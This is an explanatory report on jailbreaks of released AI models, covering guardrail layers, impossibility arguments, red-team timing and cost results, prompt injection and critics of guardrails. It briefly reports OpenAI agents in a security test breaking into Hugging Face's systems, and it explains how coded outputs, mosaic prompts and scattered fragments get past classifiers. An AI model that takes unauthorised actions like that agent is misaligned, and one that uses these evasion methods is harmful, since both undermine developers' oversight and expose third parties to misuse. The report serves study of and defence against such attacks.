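# Jailbreaks of Released AI Models: Whether They Should Change Release Decisions, and Whether Guardrails Are Fruitless

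## What is a jailbreak, and what does it get past?

A jailbreak is a way of prompting an AI model that gets past its guardrails, the measures meant to stop the model from giving prohibited output. Most of these models are large language models, which power chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. They learn from enormous amounts of text, and some of what they learn could help a person break into computers or make a weapon. Developers therefore prohibit certain uses and enforce the prohibition with two kinds of guardrails: training that leads the model to refuse, and filters that block content. "Safeguards" is a broader term that also covers monitoring, account bans and limits on access.

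Enforcement has so far been unreliable. Testers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, have posed as attackers against leading companies' systems. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, they found a jailbreak for every system they had tested, and each one worked across a range of malicious requests. Some people conclude that guardrails are pointless, others that companies should hold such models back, and others that guardrails that sometimes fail still prevent a good deal of harm. The dispute became a matter of government policy in June 2026, when a reported jailbreak led to a US order that took Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 offline.

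### The layers a request meets

A user might ask a commercial model to write ransomware, which is software that encrypts a victim's files so that the attacker can demand money for the key.

The oldest obstacle is refusal training, in which the developer trains the model on forbidden requests until it declines them. The model can use the whole conversation, so it may refuse an innocent-looking question if earlier messages make its purpose plain. But it cannot check what users claim about themselves. Developers also train the model to follow instructions and be useful. *Explained* (Kumari, 2026), a primer for the Indian newspaper Business Standard, describes jailbreaks as exploiting the gap between this aim and refusal by presenting a forbidden request in a form that resembles a permitted one. Safety training may not cover every phrasing. Output also varies between attempts, so a prompt that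 fails once may work with a small change or on a second try.

Developers have since added classifiers around the model. A classifier is a separate automated system, often a smaller AI model, that checks requests or outputs and blocks those it classifies as harmful. An input classifier checks the user's prompt and blocks a plainly worded request for ransomware. But it checks only the prompt, and if the attacker scatters fragments of the request through a large amount of harmless material, nothing in the prompt may look like a request for ransomware.

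An output classifier checks the answer as the model generates it and can cut it off part-way. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the paper that introduced Anthropic's system, uses an output classifier to stop many common jailbreaks and an input classifier to stop attempts to get round the output classifier. If the prompt has set up a code in which harmless words stand for dangerous ones, the answer looks innocent to any filter that doesn't also see the prompt.

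Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, measured how much this separation weakens the defence. They replaced the pair with a single "exchange" classifier, which checks each stretch of the answer together with the prompt that produced it. Red-teamers, who are authorised to attack a system to find its weaknesses, then tried to break both versions. They had eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and an attack counted as a serious vulnerability if it drew usefully detailed answers to more than five. They found 13 such attacks in 695,000 queries against the old pair and 2 in 226,000 against the exchange classifier, which is less than half the rate. The second rate is based on only two attacks, and the two versions guarded different Claude models, though Cunningham and colleagues doubt that this difference mattered much.

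Anthropic's final version adds a probe, a classifier that needs very little compute and works on the numbers the model produces internally as it generates text. The probe screens all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to a check that needs more compute. In Anthropic's tests, the probe and the external classifier caught partly different things.

When a classifier flags a request, the system doesn't have to simply refuse it. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), blocked requests to Fable 5 go to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and the user is notified. Anthropic can also add instructions mid-conversation to steer the model away from, for example, producing spam or malware.

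Ransomware is an easy case, because hardly anyone needs it for an honest purpose. Searching a program for security flaws is a harder case because it is dual use, meaning it has both legitimate and harmful uses. An owner who wants to fix a flaw and an intruder who wants to exploit it may type the same words. For the riskier kinds of security work, Anthropic says the difference lies in who is doing the work and under what authorisation, which a text filter cannot establish. Developers respond by setting classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, so that fewer harmful ones get through. Anthropic calls these requests the safety margin. A wide margin produces many false positives, or blocked harmless requests, by design.

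If the ransomware request gets past all this, the developer may still find it afterwards. GovAI, a research institute on AI governance, describes the usual sequence in *Preventing AI Misuse*. A user who repeatedly triggers the input filter gets a high-risk flag, and then a warning, a temporary cut in access or a ban. OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra also refuses a broader range of requests from accounts that OpenAI considers higher risk, according to the company's *Path to Astra* (2026). Monitoring can also cover many conversations together, so it may expose a project whose separate pieces all looked harmless. Its main limitation is that the first answer has usually gone out before anyone acts. Customers also lose some privacy. Anthropic, for example, made 30-day retention of customer data a condition of using Fable 5, so that its staff could study jailbreaks.

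The remaining layer controls who may use which version of the model. Under trusted access, a developer gives vetted users a version with fewer restrictions. Anthropic did this with Mythos 5, which has the same underlying model as Fable 5 but fewer safeguards, and released it only to a small number of partners for defensive security work. Access control addresses who is asking, which filters can't determine, but it works only as far as the developer can verify who its users are. When the June order barred foreign nationals from both models, Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it shut out everybody.

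### Why developers stack the layers

Each of these measures fails on its own, so developers combine them, which security engineers call defence in depth. If each of three layers missed one harmful request in ten, and the misses were independent, all three together would miss one in a thousand. Attackers try to make the layers fail together by looking for a disguise that defeats several at once. They beat the first Constitutional Classifiers this way, with a single trick that could hide the request from one filter and the answer from the other. A further layer therefore helps most when it catches attacks that the existing layers miss.

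Developers do not promise that their safeguards will stop every jailbreak. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, Anthropic doubted that any developer can currently achieve perfect resistance. It said it aimed instead to keep jailbreaks either narrow in what they unlock or very expensive to produce, and to use monitoring to shut down the attacks that succeed.

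Nearly all of this assumes that the model runs on computers the developer controls. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, which are the numbers that make up the trained system. The UK AI Security Institute points out that a user can then remove the refusal training with few resources and switch off any filter, and that the developer cannot fix copies it no longer hosts.

Developers also differ on which layers a jailbreak gets past. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses the word for prompts that get past the model's refusal training, and OpenAI ran its jailbreak tests without the classifiers that surround the model in public use. Anthropic uses "jailbreak" and "bypass" interchangeably for techniques that get past a model's safeguards in general. A prompt can therefore be a jailbreak in OpenAI's sense even if a classifier blocks the answer before it reaches the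 user. Published success rates are hard to compare without knowing which layers were switched on.

### Universal and narrow jailbreaks

The best-known early jailbreaks were the "Do Anything Now" (DAN) prompts, which appeared soon after ChatGPT launched in late 2022. In *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), Ben Hayum of CNAS, a Washington think tank, explains that they were so effective because a user could add the same block of text to almost any forbidden question and get an answer, whether the subject was hacking, chemical and biological weapons, or prohibited sexual content. Hayum writes that jailbreaking was trivial then. Developers later added classifiers, which force an attacker to fool several systems instead of one.

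DAN was a universal jailbreak, a single technique that unlocks a wide range of prohibited requests. A narrow jailbreak unlocks only one or a few specific behaviours. Definitions differ on how wide the range has to be. Hayum describes the same text working on many different requests, possibly in unrelated fields. Cunningham and colleagues call a technique universal if it consistently gets past the safeguards on most of the target questions within a single field, in their case weapons of mass destruction. The second definition is easier to test, but under it a report of "no universal jailbreak found" applies only to the field tested and doesn't show how the model would perform in others.

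Breadth matters because many harmful projects have several steps, and a narrow jailbreak may help an attacker with only one of them. But breadth alone is a poor guide to danger. Anthropic separates out minor jailbreaks that reach only into the safety margin, where the classifier was blocking requests that were very unlikely to do harm. Danger also depends on uplift, which is what the model adds to what an attacker could already do with other tools. A jailbreak that extracts only what an ordinary security scanner would have found provides almost no uplift. Current draft severity scales count both uplift and breadth.

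Jailbreaks also differ in how long they have to keep working. To get one prohibited answer from a chatbot, a jailbreak has to work only once. An agent is a model that carries out a long task by running software and acting on the results. Its safeguards have many more chances to intervene, and the jailbreak has to get past them every time. CNAS reports that the UK institute developed a jailbreak of Fable 5 for single exchanges within hours but needed days to extend it to agentic work. Jailbreaking an agent also has greater consequences, because an agent with access to a company's files or systems can do the damage directly, whereas a chatbot produces text that somebody must then use. OpenAI therefore scores the actions an agent takes during a task as well as its final message.

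### Prompt injection and leaked instructions

News reports often mention jailbreaks alongside two other problems. The first is prompt injection. In indirect prompt injection, someone plants instructions in a web page, email or document that an agent will process, and the agent follows them against the wishes of the person it is working for. The user, who is the attacker in a jailbreak, is the victim here, and the harm may be theft of the user's own data. OpenAI also describes direct injection, in which a user tries to override the instructions of the developer or of the business running the service. This can overlap with jailbreaking, but the user is trying to change whose instructions the model follows, and may want output that is harmless.

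The second is the leaking of a system prompt, the instructions a developer places before every conversation. Extracting them unlocks no prohibited capability, though it can look like skilled hacking. Anthropic publishes its own system prompts and does not try to prevent such leaks.

A model may also do harm when nobody has tricked it. In 2026, OpenAI agents that were taking a security test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI treats unauthorised action by a model as a different danger from misuse by a person, and monitors the two separately. A guardrail against malicious users does not necessarily help against unauthorised action.

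### What a developer can do about a bypass

A developer may learn of a bypass from its own red-teamers before release, or later from customers, rivals, independent researchers or a public post. Security researchers favour coordinated disclosure, in which the finder reports the flaw privately and gives the developer an agreed period to fix it before publishing. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that people who find jailbreaks still lack a safe and reliable way to do this.

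Once the developer knows about a jailbreak, it must decide whether to release, limit, delay, patch or withdraw the model. A release decision can combine several of these options.

- Ship anyway, or leave the model up. Anthropic released Fable 5 while saying openly that universal jailbreaks would probably turn up in time.
- Patch the specific hole. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that companies can usually do this once they know of a jailbreak. After the June report about Fable 5, Anthropic trained a new classifier that, by its own figures, blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases.
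- Widen the filter, so that it also catches variants nobody has found yet. Anthropic gave Fable 5 a larger safety margin than any earlier model. The move is reversible, and Anthropic later narrowed the model's biology filter so that it blocked far fewer harmless requests.
- Restrict access to the risky capability. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI planned a broad release of Astra but confined its most advanced security features to a small group of testers.
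- Delay. OpenAI held back parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened its protections against misuse and against unauthorised actions by the model.
- Withdraw the model, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 12 June 2026, under a government order it disagreed with.

### Two questions that are easy to confuse

People arguing about jailbreaks often confuse the question of whether guardrails are worth having with the question of whether a given bypass should change a release decision. Answering the first question requires comparing the harm people do with a guarded model to the harm they would do with the same model unguarded. A guardrail can be worth having even if skilled attackers get past it every month. The answer to the second question depends on what the bypass unlocks, whether other tools already offer the same thing, how quickly the developer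 can fix the vulnerability, and what legitimate users lose in the meantime.

Whether guardrails work and whether a jailbreak should change a release decision are separate questions. In its June statement, Anthropic answered both in its own favour, saying that its safeguards greatly reduced misuse and that a narrow bypass was no reason to recall a model with hundreds of millions of users. One can accept the first claim without accepting the second. OpenAI cleared Astra for release because it judged that its safeguards sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. When a release depends on that judgment, a serious failure of the safeguards counts against the release. Even someone who thinks guardrails are worthless need not oppose release if they also believe that the unguarded model would add little to what attackers can already do.

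## Can a guardrail be made unbreakable, and how hard are today's to break?

The value of a guardrail depends partly on how much effort it takes to get past it. The UK AI Security Institute has broken every system it has tested, but that could just mean developers haven't tried hard enough yet. Several researchers have gone further and argued on mathematical grounds that nobody can build a guardrail without gaps. Their arguments rest on different assumptions, and most don't show how hard the gaps are to find.

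### The argument from incompleteness

The broadest claim is in *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2025), by Apostol Vassilev of NIST, the US standards agency. He argues that no set of guardrails for any kind of AI system, present or future, can reliably stop people from extracting information that the system contains and its operator wants to withhold.

Part of his case is informal. A guardrail has to infer what the user means from ambiguous language. A question about how people break bank encryption could come from a historian, a cryptography student or a thief. A policy's finite set of rules also has to cover unlimited ways of phrasing a harmful request.

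Vassilev's six-step formal proof adapts Gödel's incompleteness theorem of 1931, according to which any finite set of mathematical rules leaves some true statements unprovable. It uses a later version by the mathematician Gregory Chaitin, which concerns the length of computer programs.

1. An operator's policy divides prompts into acceptable ones, which the system answers, and unacceptable ones, which it blocks. Vassilev first assumes an ideal system with no limit on computing power or on the length of a prompt.
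2. There are infinitely many unacceptable prompts, because anyone can make an unacceptable prompt longer by adding harmless text to it.
3. A "checker" is a program that receives a statement and a proposed proof, and accepts the statement only if it is true and the proof is valid. Vassilev treats all guardrails as checkers.
4. Take a large number n and consider the statement "every program that prints prompt x is longer than n bits". Only finitely many programs have n bits or fewer, and each prints at most one prompt. The statement is therefore true of infinitely many unacceptable prompts.
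5. Now write a program that searches through all unacceptable prompts and all possible proofs, and prints the first prompt for which the checker accepts the statement. Apart from a fixed amount of code, this program contains only the number n, which takes about log₂ n bits to write down. If n is large enough, the whole program is much shorter than n bits.
6. If this program ever printed a prompt, a short program would have printed something that no short program can print. So it never prints anything, which means that the checker never accepts the statement for any prompt, although the statement is true of infinitely many.

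Vassilev's proof doesn't establish its conclusion that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy. The statement that the checker cannot prove is about the length of the programs that print a prompt, not whether the prompt is harmful, and a filter can block a prompt without any information about the shortest program that prints it. The prompts in the proof are also, by definition, ones that the policy already blocks. All six steps of the proof apply unchanged to a system that refuses every prompt, which nobody can jailbreak.

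Real systems accept only prompts that fit into their context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. Vassilev gives a second proof for this case, but it has the same gap. Because the number of prompts is finite, an enormous table could in principle list the right decision for each one, provided that decision depended only on the text. (For dual-use requests, it also depends on who is asking.) Vassilev is more convincing when he points out that there aren't enough resources on Earth to test every prompt that fits into a modern context window, so developers can only test a sample.

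Despite his theorem, he recommends that defenders keep searching for new attacks and updating the policy to cover them, because attackers cannot use the proof to construct a working prompt, and a prompt that beats the old policy may fail against an updated one.

### Answers in code and answers in pieces

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, stay closer to how people actually attack models. They define censorship as any method that checks a model's inputs or outputs against a set of permitted texts and replaces anything outside the set, for instance with a refusal. They ask whether this can work when the rule concerns a text's meaning and not just its words.

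Glukhov and colleagues begin with computer code. According to Rice's theorem, a classic result in the theory of computation, no general procedure can determine from a program's code whether it behaves in a given way, if some programs behave that way and others don't. A filter that correctly separated all harmful programs from all harmless ones would be such a procedure, so it cannot exist. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) applies the same theorem to verifying an AI system's alignment. Glukhov and colleagues concede that the theorem assumes unlimited memory, which no real computer has, so it does not strictly apply in practice. They still take it as a sign of how hard the task is, and point to the trouble antivirus researchers have recognising malicious programs.

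Their next argument does cover outputs of limited length. Suppose a user can tell the model to write its answer in a code that the user can later decode. A harmful answer is still harmful in code, so a filter based on meaning should block the coded version too. But any harmless-looking text stands for a harmful one in some code, and a filter that has access only to the output, not the user's code, cannot rule this out. To block everything that might be a harmful text in code, it would have to block every output. The only other way to treat a text and its coded versions alike is to permit every output.

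This proof depends on counting an output as forbidden if some user could conceivably decode it into something harmful, whereas a real filter can go by what is likely. The user also has to explain the code to the model, and a filter that checks the prompt together with the answer, as Anthropic's exchange classifier does, can look for that explanation. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that they have proved nothing similar for input filters, but they argue that if the user's instructions amount to a program, the only sure way to find out what they produce is to run them. The model must also apply the code without errors. Language models in 2023 often failed to do this on their own, but a tool for running programs solves that problem.

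Instead of disguising a request, an attacker can also ask for the answer in pieces, which Glukhov and colleagues call a mosaic prompt. Their example is ransomware. Its separate functions can each be harmless, so a user could request them in unrelated conversations and combine them afterwards. No filter that judges one answer at a time can prevent this without severely restricting what the model can do. At the extreme, the developer could limit the model to a list of pre-approved answers, which would be secure but of very little use. The attacker needs to know how the pieces fit together, or get the model to explain it, so the method suits people who already have some expertise.

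Glukhov and colleagues conclude that developers should stop expecting a better filter to solve the problem and instead treat it as a matter of computer security, where people routinely manage risks they cannot eliminate. They recommend access controls and monitoring of users, both of which the large developers have since adopted.

### A bound on the length of the prompt

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, study the model itself and leave out the filters around it. They describe the model's output as a mixture of two components, one badly behaved (P₋) and one well behaved (P₊):

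P = α P₋ + (1 − α) P₊

Here α is the weight of the badly behaved component before any prompt. Safety training makes α small. But if a prompt is text that the badly behaved component would be likely to write, that component's weight grows with every sentence, and the model continues in the same way. The number β measures how much the two components differ per sentence, and so how fast the weight shifts.

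Wolf and colleagues score behaviour from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good). They prove that some prompt will bring the model's average score to within ε of the badly behaved component's level, and that this prompt needs a length, in sentences, of only

(1/β) × (log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4).

Making bad behavior rarer through safety training adds little to the length of the prompt an attacker needs, because that length grows only with the logarithm of 1/α. For Meta's Llama models, Wolf and colleagues estimated log 1/α at between 18 and 30, and β at between 5 and 20. If further training made the badly behaved component a thousand times rarer and left β unchanged, log 1/α would rise by about 6.9, and the attacker would need between a third of a sentence and one and a half sentences more. Training also seems to raise β, which shortens the prompt. In the experiments, β was about five times higher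 for a model with safety training than for one without it.

To test the theory, Wolf and colleagues trained a copy of Llama 2's chat version to behave badly, then fed the copy's sentences to the original. The original began to behave badly after roughly three sentences, as the theory predicted, and an instruction to behave well delayed this by about one sentence. The attack is harder in conversation, because each refusal becomes part of the text the model continues from.

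The theorem assumes that α is greater than zero, so it would not apply to a model from which training had removed the behaviour entirely. It also does not cover separate classifiers, which could recognise and block a prompt that would have worked on the model. The experiments tested behaviours such as expressing anti-immigration views, which are very different from weapons design. Wolf and colleagues suggest that a limit on prompt length could in theory serve as a guardrail, but by their own numbers the limit would have to be a few sentences, which would make the model useless for most purposes.

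### Why a proof that a bypass exists is not enough

None of these works shows that a bypass is easy to find. Wolf and colleagues come closest, but a prompt's length doesn't measure how hard it is to find. Their method required a badly behaved copy of the model, which an attacker on a closed commercial system would have to approximate.

How hard a guardrail is to break matters as well as whether it can be broken, as encryption shows. Anyone can break a cipher in principle by trying every possible key, but people still rely on ciphers because the search would take far too long. Nobody can count the prompts that would get past a given set of guardrails the way one can count a cipher's keys, so the only way to learn how hard it is to find such a prompt is to have people try.

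There is also a simpler reason than any theorem to expect jailbreaks to succeed. CNAS explains that a model learns where to refuse from examples, and no model generalises perfectly from its examples, so there will always be some harmful requests that it fails to refuse. But CNAS adds that good defences can make those requests very hard to find.

### How long expert testers need

The clearest evidence of progress comes from *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by a member of the UK AI Security Institute. His team looks for universal jailbreaks that keep working over many interactions. The team broke one model in about 10 minutes, using a public attack it already knew. A model released six months later took over seven hours, about forty times as long.

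Luck alone is unlikely to explain the gap, although a single first break is a noisy measurement. If breaks came at random and took seven hours on average, a team would find one within 10 minutes only about 2% of the time. The size of the improvement is less certain. The first figure is low because a suitable attack was already available, but Davies says that his team's attacks become more sophisticated whenever defences improve, so the second model may have faced a stronger attacker.

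The improvement is also uneven. One model took about five hours to break for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other kinds of harmful requests. Breaking the latest models from different companies took from about 30 minutes to about five hours. This helps explain why public reports about jailbreaks seem to contradict each other. A company can truthfully report that its model is very robust against requests about biological weapons, while users post toxic output from the same model on the day of release.

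Davies attributes the progress to deliberate investment, for example in classifiers, rather than to models becoming more intelligent. His evidence is a competition that the institute ran with Gray Swan, a company that organises contests in attacking AI models. More capable models were somewhat more robust, but a model's score on a test of scientific knowledge accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in robustness. If he is right, a company that neglects its guardrails will have weak ones, however capable its model is.

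Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers came from this kind of investment. Attackers got past the first version, and Cunningham and colleagues then found that checking the prompt and answer together more than halved the rate of serious failures. In January 2026, according to CNAS, red-teamers for the first time found no universal jailbreak, after more than 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts against Anthropic's defences, though they did find narrow ones.

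These 1,700 hours aren't directly comparable with the institute's seven, because they are the combined hours of all the testers, and the tests concerned weapons of mass destruction, the field that Anthropic had worked hardest to protect. The number of attempts is also less impressive than it looks, because at almost two a minute, many must have been small variations on the same idea. Still, a large group of people tried for a long time to find a universal jailbreak and failed, which would have been hard to imagine when anyone could jailbreak a model by pasting in the DAN prompt.

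Automated attacks have since made bypasses easier to find again. In April 2026, the UK institute found a universal jailbreak of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in six hours.

### What it costs to break four leading models

The hours needed to break a guardrail depend heavily on who is attacking, which makes it difficult to compare different companies' models. FAR.AI, a nonprofit that researches AI security, tried to solve this by running the same attacks on four models and calculating how much a successful attack cost. It published the results in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* in July 2026.

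FAR.AI collected more than 60 publicly documented jailbreak techniques and broke them into components that software could recombine. It then ran 1,000 randomly assembled attacks and 500 expert-guided ones against each model, according to *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026). The harmful requests covered five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. An attack counted as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on more than three quarters of the requests in at least one domain.

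| Model | Universal jailbreaks from 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks from 500 expert-guided attacks | Average cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (xAI) | 63 | 385 | about $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 18 | 231 | about $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | above $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | above $14,200 |

In cybersecurity, Grok's weakest domain, the price was $24. Some of the building blocks came from public forums and code repositories, where FAR.AI estimates a person could find them in about 15 minutes.

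The headline prices are for an attacker with little skill who combines techniques at random. About one random attack in 16 worked on Grok and about one in 56 on Gemini. When experts chose the combinations, 77% worked on Grok and 46% on Gemini. A skilled attacker would therefore need far fewer attempts than the prices are based on, and FAR.AI calls its own figures optimistic.

FAR.AI's technical report, *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), describes the $14,200 figure for the two unbroken models as a statistical lower bound, not the cost of a jailbreak that someone found. If any combination that the toolkit can produce is a universal jailbreak, finding it at random would probably cost at least this much, but there may be no such combination. The bound also doesn't cover attacks that the toolkit doesn't contain. FAR.AI deliberately held some attacks back, and it warns that a model on which it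 found nothing is not certified secure.

The comparison does show that the weakness of Grok and Gemini was avoidable. All four models faced the same attacks, and two withstood all 1,500. FAR.AI says that every weakness it found belongs to a known class of attack that other developers already defend against. The theorems about perfect guardrails don't explain why a model could be broken for $58.

### How GPT-5.6 Sol could both hold and break

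GPT-5.6 Sol's clean record on the leaderboard seems to conflict with the UK institute's findings from weeks earlier. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published on 9 July, the institute found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round of its testing, often within hours. Some worked for long agentic tasks, such as finding vulnerabilities and developing exploits, and didn't seem to make the model less skilled.

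The two results are compatible because the attackers were very different. FAR.AI recombined public techniques. The institute's experts worked on this one system over several rounds, and OpenAI gave them information that no ordinary attacker has. They could read the reasoning of the model that monitors for dangerous content and the exact wording of the policy it enforces, and see at once how the classifiers had labelled each attempt. Testing with this access shows where the weak points are, but an outsider would need longer to find them.

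Before launching the model, OpenAI worked to fix the specific jailbreaks that the institute had reported, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones. FAR.AI's results came after the launch.

OpenAI's own search supports the same reading. It spent over 700,000 hours of computing time on A100 graphics processors searching automatically for universal jailbreaks. Even at ten cents an hour, that would cost $70,000, several times FAR.AI's lower bound, although OpenAI divided the computing time among several search methods. The search found universal jailbreaks, and OpenAI tested the best one on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks that each take a model hundreds of steps. With blocking switched off, the jailbroken model solved 83.0% of the tasks, against 83.6% for the same model without the jailbreak, so the jailbreak barely reduced its abilities. With the safeguards on,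 the attacker could complete 10.0% of the tasks at first and none after OpenAI added further protections, though the last figure applies only to that one attack.

The institute's successes were in cybersecurity, probably because OpenAI's monitoring system is weaker there. On test sets that OpenAI made deliberately difficult, the system caught 94.8% of the dangerous biology examples but only 80.6% of the cybersecurity ones. Davies had described a similar difference between domains in December 2025.

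Fable 5 also held against FAR.AI's attacks, although before its launch the UK institute had developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours. For both models, "unbroken" means that a search through known techniques did not break them.

Such results also go out of date quickly. In August OpenAI released a new version of GPT-5.6 Sol under the same name but kept using the July version in some of its products. A test result applies only to the model version and safeguards tested, and published rankings seldom make that obvious.

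### A newer ranking that mostly measures something else

In December 2026 Gray Swan launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker, which compares leading models on 17 benchmarks. Its most striking security figures are for prompt injection rather than jailbreaks, so it is not an update of FAR.AI's leaderboard.

According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 2.3% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3% against Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Fakti.bg, a Bulgarian news site, gives 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. A year earlier, Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI* (2025) cited a success rate of about 50% within ten attempts from the International AI Safety Report. Gemini's rate is much lower, but the tests were different, so this is only a rough indication of progress.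 Gray Swan's *Latest News* describes a contest in which 464 red-teamers made more than 272,000 prompt injection attacks on 13 leading models, and some attacks succeeded against every model.

A good score on prompt injection is no evidence of resistance to jailbreaks. Resisting injection means continuing to serve the user when a document contains contrary orders, whereas resisting a jailbreak means refusing the user. Google's models illustrate the risk of confusing the two, since Gemini 4 leads Gray Swan's prompt injection table and Gemini 3.1 Pro did badly on FAR.AI's jailbreak table. The newer model may well resist jailbreaks better too, but its injection score doesn't establish that.

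One of the tracker's findings does concern misuse by the user. iAfrica reports that Gray Swan found that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weaken under sustained pressure. The UK institute has similarly seen that a model's safeguards can last for hours and still fail.

### What hours and dollars leave out

The time or money an attacker spends before the first break measures how hard it was for that attacker to find a working technique. This is useful for comparing models that faced the same attacker, or for tracking one team's results over time. Davies calls time "a pretty rough metric", and FAR.AI stresses that its dollar figures measure how hard an attack is to find, not a market price.

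Neither figure translates easily into the effort a real criminal would need. The institute's testers have years of practice and sometimes privileged access, so a novice on an ordinary account would normally take much longer. But once someone has found a working jailbreak, even a novice with a copy can use it immediately, and it will keep working until the developer fixes it. Attackers may also be able to search for jailbreaks on a weakly defended model and try them on a better-defended one. Zou reports in *Current State of AI Agent Security* that between 15% and 50% of successful attacks in Gray Swan's contests also worked on other models, though these attacks were mainly prompt injections.

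The figures also don't show how much harm a jailbreak makes possible. FAR.AI's $24 is the price of getting Grok to comply with most of a set of harmful cybersecurity requests, not a measure of how much the answers would help someone who already has search engines and ordinary hacking tools. A cheap jailbreak of a less capable model may also be worth less to an attacker than an expensive jailbreak of a more capable one.

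Finally, an attacker may have a lot of work left after the first break. OpenAI argues that serious cyberattacks take a model dozens to hundreds of steps, and that if each step needs its own jailbreak, the effort required rises exponentially. That holds only if a block has lasting consequences, such as a ban that forces the attacker to start again. Suppose an attack has 100 steps, each with a 95% chance of getting past the safeguards. If one block ends the attempt, fewer than one attempt in 100 will succeed. If the attacker can retry the blocked step, the attack takes about 105 tries in total, so the safeguards are hardly an obstacle. A universal jailbreak can remove the difficulty even when blocks have lasting consequences, because the attacker can use it at every step.

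## If every guardrail can be broken, are guardrails fruitless?

Experts still break even the best-defended models, though it may take hours or days. Several prominent critics conclude that guardrails achieve little or nothing. These critics largely agree about the facts, but some want companies to stop restricting what models will say, while one wants society to restrict the models themselves.

### What the critics recommend

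Pliny the Liberator is a pseudonymous hacker known for jailbreaking nearly every major model. He and a colleague, John V, lead BT6, a group of 28 hackers who test AI systems for weaknesses. The two explained their position in *Jailbreaking AGI*, a 2025 interview on the Latent Space podcast.

Pliny objects to guardrails partly on principle. He believes that information and speech should be free, and he expects human minds and AI to become so closely linked that restrictions on one will carry over to the other. He also thinks guardrails don't work, because the range of possible prompts keeps growing and defenders can never cover it all, and because an experienced attacker who meets resistance will quickly switch to another model. He argues that each added layer also makes the model less capable and less creative. He grants that guardrails help companies with public relations and business customers.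 The interview compares them to airport pat-downs, calling them "security theater", in which being seen to act matters more than whether the action works.

Pliny and John V do want safety work, but in the physical world, which Pliny calls "meatspace". In their paid work, they look for ways an agent might, for example, leak a customer's credit card number, and they recommend fixing the surrounding software before retraining the model.

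Sander Schulhoff, in *The AI Security Industry is Bullshit*, puts it more bluntly: "Guardrails don't work." Schulhoff ran HackAPrompt, a contest that collected more than 600,000 attacks on AI models. He mainly criticizes companies that sell filters to other businesses. These companies usually test a filter on a fixed list of prompts that people wrote to attack other models, so the filter scores well. But a real attacker adapts to the filter. When Schulhoff and researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic adapted their attacks to a range of defences, they broke all of them.

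Schulhoff advises businesses to assume that someone will fool the model, and to limit the damage it can then do. They should run the model's code in isolation and give the model only the data that the user may see. If a user asks for a summary of recent emails, the system can let the model read emails but not send them, so an instruction hidden in one email can't make it forward the others to a thief. This helps less when the task requires sending emails. It also doesn't stop a user from getting prohibited information from the model, which Schulhoff acknowledges only the model's developer can prevent. His slogan is therefore broader than his argument, which is mostly about what businesses should buy.

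Guillaume Verdon, a physicist and a founder of the pro-technology movement effective accelerationism, blames researchers for the persistence of jailbreaks, calling it a failure of safety research. That judgment of the field's record is as consistent with demanding better research as with giving up.

In *Trump asks the impossible of Anthropic* (2026), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus agrees with Pliny that nobody can secure large language models, but draws nearly the opposite conclusion. A guardrail must be neither too strict nor too permissive, and he thinks none has managed it. He regards this as a problem with generative AI in general, and says we must either curtail these models until someone invents a better technology or live with the consequences.

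### An argument that doesn't depend on jailbreaks

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists who often criticise exaggerated claims about AI, argued in March 2024 that much misuse doesn't require a jailbreak. In Normal Tech's *AI safety is not a model property*, they describe jailbreaks themselves as potentially fixable.

A phishing email tries to lure its reader to a malicious website, but the email itself may contain nothing unusual. The harmful part is on the website, which the model never sees, so a model could reliably refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing to write any emails. Similarly, someone planning a biological attack would mostly ask about ordinary laboratory work, and someone spreading disinformation could ask for accurate news summaries and add the misleading context separately. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the main defences belong where the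 attack arrives. Email scanners and lists of dangerous web addresses stop phishing whether a person or a model wrote the message.

Narayanan and Kapoor still see a use for guardrails. They think it's important that models refuse to produce material that is harmful whatever anyone does with it, such as AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. Cullen O'Keefe replied in *AI safety is sometimes a model property* (2024) that some measures belong in the model and others in the system around it, and that blanket statements against either are unhelpful. Since Narayanan and Kapoor allow exceptions, they and O'Keefe mostly disagree about how many there are.

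Agents have since weakened part of the argument that models lack the context to recognize misuse. A model that writes one email has little context for judging it, but an agent that carries out a whole phishing campaign has more, because it also builds the website and handles the stolen passwords. That context still doesn't show whether the agent is working for a criminal or for a company testing its own staff.

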